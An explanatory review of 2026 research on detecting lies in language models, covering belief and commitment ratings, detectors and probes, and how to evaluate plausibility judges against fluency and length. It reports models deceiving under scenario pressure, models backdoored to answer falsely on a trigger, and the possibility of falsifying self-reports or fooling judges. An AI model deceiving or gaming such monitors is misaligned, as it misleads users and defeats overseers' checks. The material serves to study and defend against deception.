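Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, had models rate each of their own answers twice. Belief, b, is how likely the model says the answer is to be factually correct. Commitment is how firmly it says it could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not the answer is true. For each rating the model picks one of ten phrases, running from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct" for belief, and from "barely defensible" to "fully committed defense" for commitment. Each phrase covers a tenth of the scale from 0 to 1 and counts as its midpoint, so ratings run from 0.05 to 0.95. The belief–commitment gap is the difference:

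Γ = commitment − b

In an invented example, a model that knows the Corinth Canal has no locks must give a wrong answer and make it look honest. It writes that the canal has two locks because one gulf is higher than the other, then rates this answer "almost certainly incorrect" (belief b = 0.05) but a "strong defense" (commitment = 0.65). The gap is 0.65 − 0.05 = +0.60. If it had answered truthfully, it might have given 0.95 for belief and 0.85 for commitment, a gap of −0.10. If asked only how "confident" it was in the lie, the model could reasonably have answered 0.05 or 0.65. A second model that is sincerely mistaken might also write that there are two locks, with b = 0.85 and commitment = 0.75. Its gap is also −0.10, and neither rating reveals the error.

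Asad and colleagues used five prompts, which varied what the model should answer and how it should sound:

| Condition | Answer requested | Delivery requested |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Whatever the model arrives at | None specified |
| Persuasive | Factually correct | As confident and persuasive as possible |
| Plain Falsehood | Factually incorrect | Plain, with no added authority |
| Credible Falsehood | Factually incorrect | Honest-seeming |
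| Inflated Falsehood | Factually incorrect | Honest-seeming, with maximum certainty |

The main experiments tested three open models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, on three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime supplied 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each, DeceptionBench supplied 300 scenarios with a motive to mislead, such as selling a counterfeit, and MASK, Ren and colleagues' test of lying under pressure, supplied 334 items. GPT-5-Nano, acting as a monitor, read each model's reasoning and answer, but not the ratings, and flagged responses meant to mislead someone. Its flags matched human labels well (an F1 of 0.92 for deceptive responses) but matched other models' labels less closely (82% agreement with Claude Sonnet 5 and 70% with Gemini 3.8 Flash).

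When models were not instructed to give a false answer, the monitor flagged at most 1% of their responses to the dilemmas. On the other two benchmarks, it flagged between 8% and 57%, depending on the model. Asad and colleagues call these cases emergent deception because the pressure to answer falsely comes from the scenario rather than an instruction.

The table shows average ratings for Qwen3-32B. Some gaps differ by 0.01 from the rounded ratings.

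| Responses | Belief | Commitment | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThoughtCrime, Credible Falsehood, flagged | 0.07 | 0.44 | +0.36 |
| ThoughtCrime, Inflated Falsehood, flagged | 0.05 | 0.85 | +0.80 |
| DeceptionBench, Neutral, flagged | 0.35 | 0.56 | +0.21 |
| DeceptionBench, Neutral, not flagged | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| MASK, Neutral, flagged | 0.26 | 0.46 | +0.21 |
| MASK, Neutral, not flagged | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 |

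For Qwen and GLM, commitment on average exceeded belief when a response was deceptive and fell below it otherwise. This held on DeceptionBench and MASK under the Neutral and Persuasive prompts, though GLM's gap on DeceptionBench was only 0.03 to 0.05. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern. GPT-OSS mostly didn't, but it produced few emergent deceptions to analyze.

The questionnaire may have widened the gap. It told the models that an easily defended answer could still be unlikely to be true. The Inflated Falsehood prompt also told them to report the highest confidence category they could justify, and the field for commitment was named "Confidence", while the field for belief was named "Truth Confidence". Some of the jump from 0.44 to 0.85 may just come from a model following these instructions.

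### Low belief as a warning sign

If deceptive answers come with low belief, 1 − b can serve as a lie detector that needs only one extra question. The AUROCs below measure how well low belief and low commitment separated flagged from unflagged responses when nobody had asked the model to say something false.

| Model | DeceptionBench, belief | DeceptionBench, commitment | MASK, belief | MASK, commitment |
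|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The paper's abstract gives the best of these, 0.884, as 0.89. Belief beat commitment every time, and for Qwen and GLM it also beat the gap, Γ. So Γ describes deceptive answers well, but belief alone detects them better. The GPT-OSS figures are shaky because there were fewer than 30 flagged responses per benchmark.

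The AUROC for instructed deception was as high as 0.99, for GPT-OSS on the dilemmas. I would consider this weak evidence on its own, because it pools all five prompts.

Almost every flagged response came from a falsehood prompt, and almost every unflagged one came from the other two. Calculations from the published flag rates show that a detector given only the model's prompt, without the response, would also score about 0.99.

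It is also unclear what "factually correct" means for some of these answers. In one DeceptionBench example, Qwen proposed selling a counterfeit by emphasizing its luxurious look without naming the brand, and rated its belief in the answer at 0.05. A sales strategy isn't true or false, so the low rating probably meant something closer to "this is wrong to do". The ethical dilemmas have the same problem. MASK is the cleaner test because each item includes a true statement to compare the answer with, and belief still worked well there for Qwen and GLM.

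### Does the judge have to be the author?

A model that has just given a false answer on instruction may report low belief in it only because the instruction is still in its context. To test this, Asad and colleagues showed each model its answer again in a fresh context, with the original question but without the instruction, the reasoning or the earlier ratings. They also computed P(True), which broadly agreed with the new ratings for Qwen but not for GLM.

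Qwen and GPT-OSS still assigned a belief of about 0.05 to their instructed falsehoods on the dilemmas. On the other benchmarks, removing the instruction usually raised belief, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27. The table below shows how average belief changed for responses to the Neutral prompt, with unflagged responses first in each cell and flagged ones second.

| Model and benchmark | Original context | Fresh context |
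|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.80 / 0.36 | 0.77 / 0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.70 / 0.25 | 0.77 / 0.16 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.56 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.75 / 0.23 | 0.78 / 0.29 |

The difference between unflagged and flagged responses averages about 0.4 in both contexts. In the fresh context, the model is an ordinary closed-book judge whose only advantage is having the same knowledge as the model that wrote the answer. These averages therefore provide no evidence that the model has special access to its own dishonesty. Asad and colleagues did not report how a different model of similar ability rates the same answers, which would show whether authorship matters.

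An experiment by EleutherAI, an AI research group, suggests that another model can often be asked instead of the one that gave the answer. The researchers found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired all 120 with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest, so its wording gave no clue. Three judge models still separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. The researchers could predict which replies were lies even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82, from whether a small judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer the question itself. Models learn from much the same text, so the questions a judge can answer are a guide to the ones another model can answer.

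*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution about self-reports: what models say about themselves describes other models about as well.

### What readers prefer, and what training changes

Readers see a model's answer but not its belief rating. Asad and colleagues showed annotators pairs of deceptive responses to the same prompt and asked which was more likely to influence their thinking or decision. The annotators chose the response with higher commitment in 78% of comparisons.

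That figure is 37 out of 47, excluding ties and pairs with equal commitment, with a 95% interval of 64% to 89%. Every pair also compared the original Qwen with a version the researchers had retrained, so readers may have preferred some other feature of one model's writing. In a separate test, commitment correlated modestly (0.32) with how confident a response sounded to people. Commitment probably captures something readers notice, but the study doesn't show that it persuades them.

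Retraining Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of choosing the unethical option in a dilemma made it more committed to its deceptive answers, though none of the examples mentioned lying or confidence. Under the Neutral prompt, its commitment rose by about 0.10 on both DeceptionBench and MASK, while its average belief stayed the same. Where both versions gave deceptive answers on DeceptionBench, the share with a commitment of at least 0.85 rose from 5% to 40%. The retrained model could still recognize its deceptive responses as deceptive at least 95% of the time. But when asked which of two responses it would be more likely to write, it picked the deceptive one in 74% of DeceptionBench cases, up from 31%.

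### False answers learned in training

After other training, a model's belief in its false answers can be almost as high as in its correct ones. Asad and colleagues tested published models that their developers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's first name. Six of the twelve combinations of model and trigger worked reliably enough to analyze. When a name triggered Qwen2.5-72B, its average belief was 0.87 for its false answers and 0.89 for its correct ones, and low belief identified the false answers no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.53). In the other five combinations, the AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

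These answers may not be lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the words as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly contradicting. When a detector fails on such a model, it may have missed a lie, or the model may not have been lying.

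Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One reasons that the user is a woman, uses feminine forms when translating her sentence into French, and then denies knowing her gender. The table compares three detectors on ordinary models prompted to lie and on these trained models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. All values are medians.

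| What the detector reads | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Activations when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The threshold explains part of the collapse. The first detector looks useless by balanced accuracy but still ranks a lie above an honest answer 75% of the time. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and that threshold no longer fell between the scores for lies and those for honest answers. The rest of the collapse is a real loss of ability to tell the two apart. A judge that read the models' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning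 revealed the belief.

### From one kind of lie to another

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model had lied rather than whether its answer was true. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, including false statements under pressure, deliberate underperformance and agreement with a user's mistake. Small models did little better than chance at identifying their own lies, while Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts.

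Models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character. In the simplest versions of the two prompts, the third-person one also let the model write out a rationale, while the first-person one allowed only a single letter.

Training Gemma 3 models to answer the question raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but the AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike on the surface, such as two kinds of feigned inability. The labels are also uncertain, since GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them on review.

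In the summer of 2026, Cadenza Labs' contest *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) tested the same problem on a larger scale. It asked teams to detect statements that contradicted a model's own beliefs, and based the final ranking on data the teams had not seen. Nineteen teams submitted entries, including EleutherAI. The organizers' baseline, which had the model evaluate itself, averaged an AUROC of 0.51 on the validation data, about the same as guessing.

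In EleutherAI's best method without access to the models' internals, the small Qwen judge first answered the question without the suspect's reply in view. It then rewrote the reply as a list of factual statements, removing persona, emphasis and hedging, and judged whether the reply was honest. This averaged 0.926, and adding signals from inside the suspect model raised the average only to 0.945. Many of the contest's lies were plain factual errors, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water, not a country, so a judge with the relevant factual knowledge could catch them. EleutherAI expects the method to work less well when a model misleads by omission or has more knowledge than its judge.

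Linear probes were much less dependable. Each of the fixed probes that EleutherAI tested after the contest did very well on some kinds of lie but fell below chance on others, where it scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Self-judgment worked well when Qwen 3.5 27B was asked to assess its own conversations as if another model had produced them, but the same approach failed for Gemma and Nemotron. Still, *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entry that won on unseen data in the track allowing access to internals scored the suspect model's own judgment of its transcript.

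Al Zami and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations reveal a lie when its words can't. They used cases in which a model said "I do not know the answer", sometimes honestly and sometimes about a hazardous question it could answer. A detector built from role-played denials mostly responded to the wording, flagging 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials. A second detector, built by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, did better on identically worded replies. Its AUROC was 0.79 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.84 for a Mistral model, above the thresholds of 0.73 and 0.76 that marked the top 2.5% of random detectors. It barely beat the equivalent threshold on Qwen2.5-72B and fell short of it on Gemma 3 27B, for which there were only 34 lies to test.

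None of these experiments trained a model to falsify its reports. A model that can write a convincing lie about a canal could also rate the lie "almost certainly correct" to convince the reader.

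## How to measure what a score adds beyond fluency

To separate what a judge knows from how well an author writes, a researcher can write each claim in a true and a false version, and each of those in plain and polished wording. For one claim, the four versions might be:

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| True | The Corinth Canal has no locks. It is at sea level all the way. | The Corinth Canal, which lies at sea level throughout its length, has no locks. |
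| False | The Corinth Canal has two locks. It is above sea level in the middle. | The Corinth Canal, which rises above sea level at its midpoint, has two locks. |

Each version has 14 words and gives one reason, so neither length nor the amount of detail can explain a difference in scores. The judge should see each version in a separate conversation, because two together would reveal what the researcher had changed.

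Polishing a claim can change what it asserts. Some of Leite and colleagues' rewordings, for example, apparently became too vague to verify, so a person with access to the facts should confirm every label after editing. Invented statements may also read slightly worse than true ones. To check for this, readers who don't know the subject can rate the polish of each version without seeing the labels. The true and false versions should get about the same ratings.

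A simple classifier provides another check. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched correct and incorrect answers by length, then tested whether length alone could still separate them. The AUROC was near chance, between 0.50 and 0.53, for every model and dataset, so the matching had worked. A word-counting classifier could test the wording of the four versions in the same way.

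The set should also include facts that the model can't have memorized, labeled so that researchers can analyze them separately. A closed-book judge can only guess at these, so its d′ should be close to 0, and a clearly positive d′ would suggest that the wording reveals which version is true. Arbitrary facts work best, because models can sometimes infer a result they have never read, as they did with the neuroscience abstracts in BrainBench. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models which magistrate wrote a 2025 Constitutional Court ruling. The average score was 0.04 out of 1, the lowest for any of their 737 free-text questions. A model can't infer that name from general legal knowledge. The false version should name another magistrate from the same court, or the judge could reject it just because the name is unfamiliar.

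### Tests that already use some of these controls

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, by varying style and correctness separately. It includes correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Human annotators checked the answers to general questions and dropped a question if the answer meant to be correct was wrong or the one meant to be incorrect contained no error.

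In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". The wrong sentence scored 4.66 when it also had an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, so the clause changed the score far more than the error did. When the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, leading models of the time chose the correct one only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

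However, *RM-Bench* doesn't separate polish from length. The detailed answers to general questions are roughly ten times as long as the short ones, and within the detailed styles the incorrect answers are about 16% longer than the correct ones. A model that prefers longer text would do badly on these pairs even when the styles match.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, controlled length more closely. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer of three to five sentences and a flawed answer with one planted error. The polished versions stayed within 20% of the original length, and separate padded versions roughly doubled the length of the flawed answer. Seven models then judged which answer was better. A model counted as robust to style only if it chose the correct answer in both the plain and the polished version, so choosing the flawed answer both times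 did not count.

On the harder items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall (89.7%). But when the flaw was a missing qualification, it chose correctly only 59.2% of the time, 11 points below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The set included only items that at least one judge had got wrong, which could distort the comparison. However, on a separate hard set built without using the judges' errors, the two judges that were best at noticing omissions were also among the three worst overall.

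Asking a judge to choose between two answers can't show every effect of polish. If polish makes the judge more likely to accept any claim, and both answers are polished, the judge's choice may not change. Measuring the judge's threshold for accepting a claim, called its criterion, requires the judge to assess claims one at a time.

Rewriting can also show that style did not cause a judge's errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 student math solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points, putting them in a standard format without changing the logic. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by at least two points. Because these were the judge's worst errors, some improvement was likely by chance alone, so style probably had little to do with the failures.

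### One judge, two very different accuracies

Suppose a researcher writes 100 claims in all four versions, and a judge accepts the numbers below. The figures are invented.

| Wording | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 85 | 60 | 0.78 | −0.64 | 62.5% |
| Plain | 70 | 30 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 70% |

Polishing makes the judge accept 15 more truths and 30 more falsehoods. Its clearest effect is on the criterion, which moves from 0 to about −0.64. The judge also seems slightly worse at telling polished truths from polished falsehoods, but 100 items per cell are too few to be sure. If all the judgments are independent, the 95% interval for the fall in d′ runs from about −0.27 to 0.80. An 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size would require roughly 800 items per cell. Using the same claims in every version may reduce that number,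 since some claims are easier to judge than others however they are worded.

Now suppose two other researchers each have only half of this material. One has the polished truths and the plain falsehoods, and the other has the plain truths and the polished falsehoods.

| Collection | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished truths, plain falsehoods | 85 | 30 | 1.56 | 77.5% |
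| Plain truths, polished falsehoods | 70 | 60 | 0.27 | 55% |

One researcher would recommend the judge, and the other would call the same judge almost useless. The hotel reviews used to test deception classifiers have a similar flaw.

A judge with no knowledge can do well on the favorable collection, where true claims are polished and false ones are plain. If it accepts 80% of polished claims and 40% of plain ones, whether or not they are true, it gets 70% right on that collection and 30% right on the other, where the wording is reversed. Testing it on all four versions gives a d′ of 0 for both kinds of wording, which shows that it can't tell true claims from false ones.

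### Comparing the score with length and style

Researchers often have to use texts that other people have already written, so they can't control the wording. They can still measure the score's incremental value, meaning how much it improves a prediction based on the surface of the text:

1. Divide the claims by topic, so that no topic appears in both the training and the test set.
2. On the training topics, fit a logistic regression that predicts truth from surface measures such as length, readability and expressed certainty.
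3. Fit a second regression that also includes the plausibility score.
4. Calculate the AUROC of each regression on the test topics and subtract:

   gain = AUROC(surface measures + score) − AUROC(surface measures)

Testing on new topics matters because a regression could otherwise learn, for instance, that most claims about canals in this collection are false.

Ratings from readers who don't know the subject are a safer measure of fluency than perplexity. BrainBench showed that perplexity reflects what a model knows as well as how fluent the text is, so controlling for the judge's own perplexity could remove the knowledge that the researcher wants to measure.

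The gain can be larger than the score's own AUROC suggests. Across all four versions in the invented example, polish alone has an AUROC of 0.5 and the judge's verdicts alone have 0.66, but together they reach 0.69. A claim that the judge accepts is true 70% of the time if it is plain and 59% of the time if it is polished, so the regression can give more weight to the judge's approval of plain text. In the collection where every truth is polished and every falsehood is plain, polish alone has an AUROC of 1. The gain is then 0, even though the judge has some ability to tell truths from falsehoods, because regression can't separate truth from polish when they always occur together.

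### How much length predicts

Answer length is the simplest surface measure, and some elaborate detectors barely beat it. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared several ways of detecting wrong answers on three sets of questions. The table shows average AUROCs for two small open models. Eigenscore measures how much a model's internal activations vary across several answers to the same question.

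| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Eigenscore | 0.75 | 0.69 |

For Mistral, the length of a single answer did about as well as Eigenscore and better than perplexity. For Llama, all three detectors beat length, but only slightly when length was averaged over several answers. Eigenscore correlated with length at 0.83 to 0.89, so it may have been mostly detecting long answers.

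Wrong answers tended to be longer in that study. Manrique and colleagues, however, found that longer answers about Colombian law were somewhat more correct (a correlation of 0.21 across individual answers), partly because their scoring gave credit for each additional correct point. A rule that distrusts long answers could therefore work on one collection and mislead on another, which is another reason to test on new topics.

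*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured incremental value directly, in systems where several AI agents discuss a question before answering. Averaged over 20 combinations of system, model and question set, length alone had an AUROC of 0.66.

| Score | AUROC alone | Gain over length |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the final answer | 0.62 | 0.018 |
| Entropy of the final answer | 0.62 | 0.041 |
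| UMAS, which uses the whole discussion | 0.74 | 0.056 |

The two simpler scores, probability and entropy, look equally good by AUROC alone, but adding entropy to length improves prediction more than twice as much as adding probability does. The gain was statistically significant in 5 of the 20 combinations for the answer's probability, 12 for entropy and 14 for UMAS.

Stated confidence may add very little. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested six models on chest X-rays and found that length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the complexity of the X-ray raised it only to 0.858. Confidence could hardly help with some models, such as Qwen2-VL, whose stated confidence was 100% in 89% of its responses. Nearly three-quarters of those contained errors.

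In that study, length partly reflected which kind of question the model was answering. Models made far more errors in long diagnoses than in short answers about whether a particular finding was present. Among the short answers alone, length predicted errors slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.449. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. One model's error rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% in the longest, but within each fifth, length was nearly useless for predicting errors, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57.

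Comparing texts of similar length is a simple alternative to regression, and a good score should remain predictive in such comparisons. In *U-Space* (2026), controlling for length lowered the AUROC of length from 0.69 to 0.52, while the AUROC of the paper's proposed score fell by less than 0.02.

### Labels that share the score's bias

All these comparisons need reliable labels. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that a bias shared by the score and the labels systematically distorts AUROC. Random labeling errors only push AUROC toward 0.5, without favoring any particular score. But if a labeling method wrongly marks long answers as false, any score that gives long answers lower values will look better than it is.

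They found this problem with labels based on how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Length did well as a detector with these labels but ranked last when a language model labeled the answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised one AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96 with word-overlap labels, although the repetition added no information.

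Labels from a language model do not fully solve the problem. *The Illusion of Progress* used them too and still found length competitive, so the two studies disagree about how useful length is. More importantly, the model that labels answers might favor the same writing style as the model that scores them. Santilli and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. Labels that people have checked against the facts are safer for testing whether a score rewards style.

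Even a sensible quality rating may have almost no relation to truth. Manrique and colleagues had language models rate how directly each answer addressed the question and, separately, how well it agreed with an expert's answer. Across 11,055 answers, relevance and correctness had a correlation of only 0.08. The models' average relevance scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, while no model averaged more than 0.45 for correctness. The correlation was low partly because nearly all the answers were relevant, so their relevance scores varied little. Still, a lawyer couldn't use relevance to decide which answers to trust.

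### When false claims are rare

A judge with some ability to tell false claims from true ones can still be of little use if false claims are rare. In the invented example with plain truths and polished falsehoods, the judge catches 40% of falsehoods and rejects 30% of truths. Suppose it screens 10,000 claims, of which 5% are false.

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 200 | 2,850 | 3,050 |
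| Accepted | 300 | 6,650 | 6,950 |

Only 200 of the judge's 3,050 rejections (6.6%) are correct. Rejecting claims at random would give 5%. Of the claims the judge accepts, 4.3% are false, so relying on them is hardly safer than relying on all the claims.

The odds that a claim is false start at 1 to 19, and a rejection multiplies them by 0.40/0.30, or about 1.3. For half of the rejections to be correct, a rejection would have to multiply the odds by 19. A judge that still rejected 40% of falsehoods could then reject only 2.1% of truths, which requires a d′ of about 1.8 instead of 0.27.

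Catching many errors is therefore not enough. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a judge that found every error but also raised an average of 9.45 false alarms. The paper recommends assessing judges by precision, the share of their flags that are correct, but notes that a judge can achieve high precision by flagging almost nothing.

When errors are very common, a judge can get a high F1 score (which combines precision with the share of errors caught) by flagging everything. Wang and Li checked a language model judge against people on 210 responses, of which 172 contained errors. The judge flagged 171 of those 172, but also 34 of the 38 responses without errors. Its F1 was 0.907, while flagging all 210 responses would have given an F1 of 0.90.

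Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, address the reverse problem, in which a rater who accepts every answer looks accurate because most answers are correct. To measure whether a justification helps a rater judge an answer, they divide the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without the justification. They then average the rater's accuracy with the justification across the groups, weighting each group equally. Rephrasing justifications in a different style did not help raters catch errors by this measure, but adding information from an outside fact-check did.

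### What to report

An evaluation of a plausibility score should state:

- the share of false claims that the judge accepts and the share of true claims that it rejects
- d′ and c, or AUROC and the chosen threshold if the score is a number
- these results separately for plain and polished text, and for facts the model can't have memorized
- the share of false claims in the test and the share expected in use
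- the results after writers have adapted to the judge

The two error rates can reveal a strong bias in a judge that seems accurate. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked whether short science answers contained particular points. It was wrong only 4.7% of the time overall, but it marked 10.4% of the missing points as present and just 0.1% of the present points as missing. Nearly all its errors therefore gave answers credit for points they lacked, which would help a deceptive writer.

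Some measures of a judge's bias toward accepting or rejecting claims depend on what share of the claims are false. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports leniency, the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer. On plain text, the judge in the invented example accepts 30% of falsehoods and rejects 30% of truths, so its leniency is 50% when half the claims are false. When 5% are false, its leniency drops to 5%, although the judge hasn't become any stricter. The two error rates don't depend on the share of false claims, so both stay at 30%.

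The results also need confidence intervals that account for related items. Zhu calculated intervals by resampling whole questions, because the judge's errors clustered by question. Researchers testing four versions of each claim should likewise resample whole claims, keeping the versions together. Statistics that need no labels can't replace these measurements. A common measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for perfectly correct ones, so it couldn't be used to detect the judge's errors.

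Researchers can test adapted writing by letting people or models revise their claims after seeing the judge's verdicts. In the invented example, the judge accepts 60% of polished falsehoods at the first attempt. If each of three versions had an independent 60% chance, a writer who could submit all three would get 94% of falsehoods accepted, more than the 85% of polished truths that pass. Real attempts are not independent, because a judge that detects the false content may reject every version, so researchers have to measure the effect. They should report how many attempts writers had and what feedback they got, and let honest writers revise their claims too.

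Writers may also find weaknesses unrelated to polish. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* includes a separate set of answers that other researchers had altered to exploit judges' biases. Among the abilities that could be compared, the judges' ability to choose the correct answer regardless of which answer came first declined most on average.
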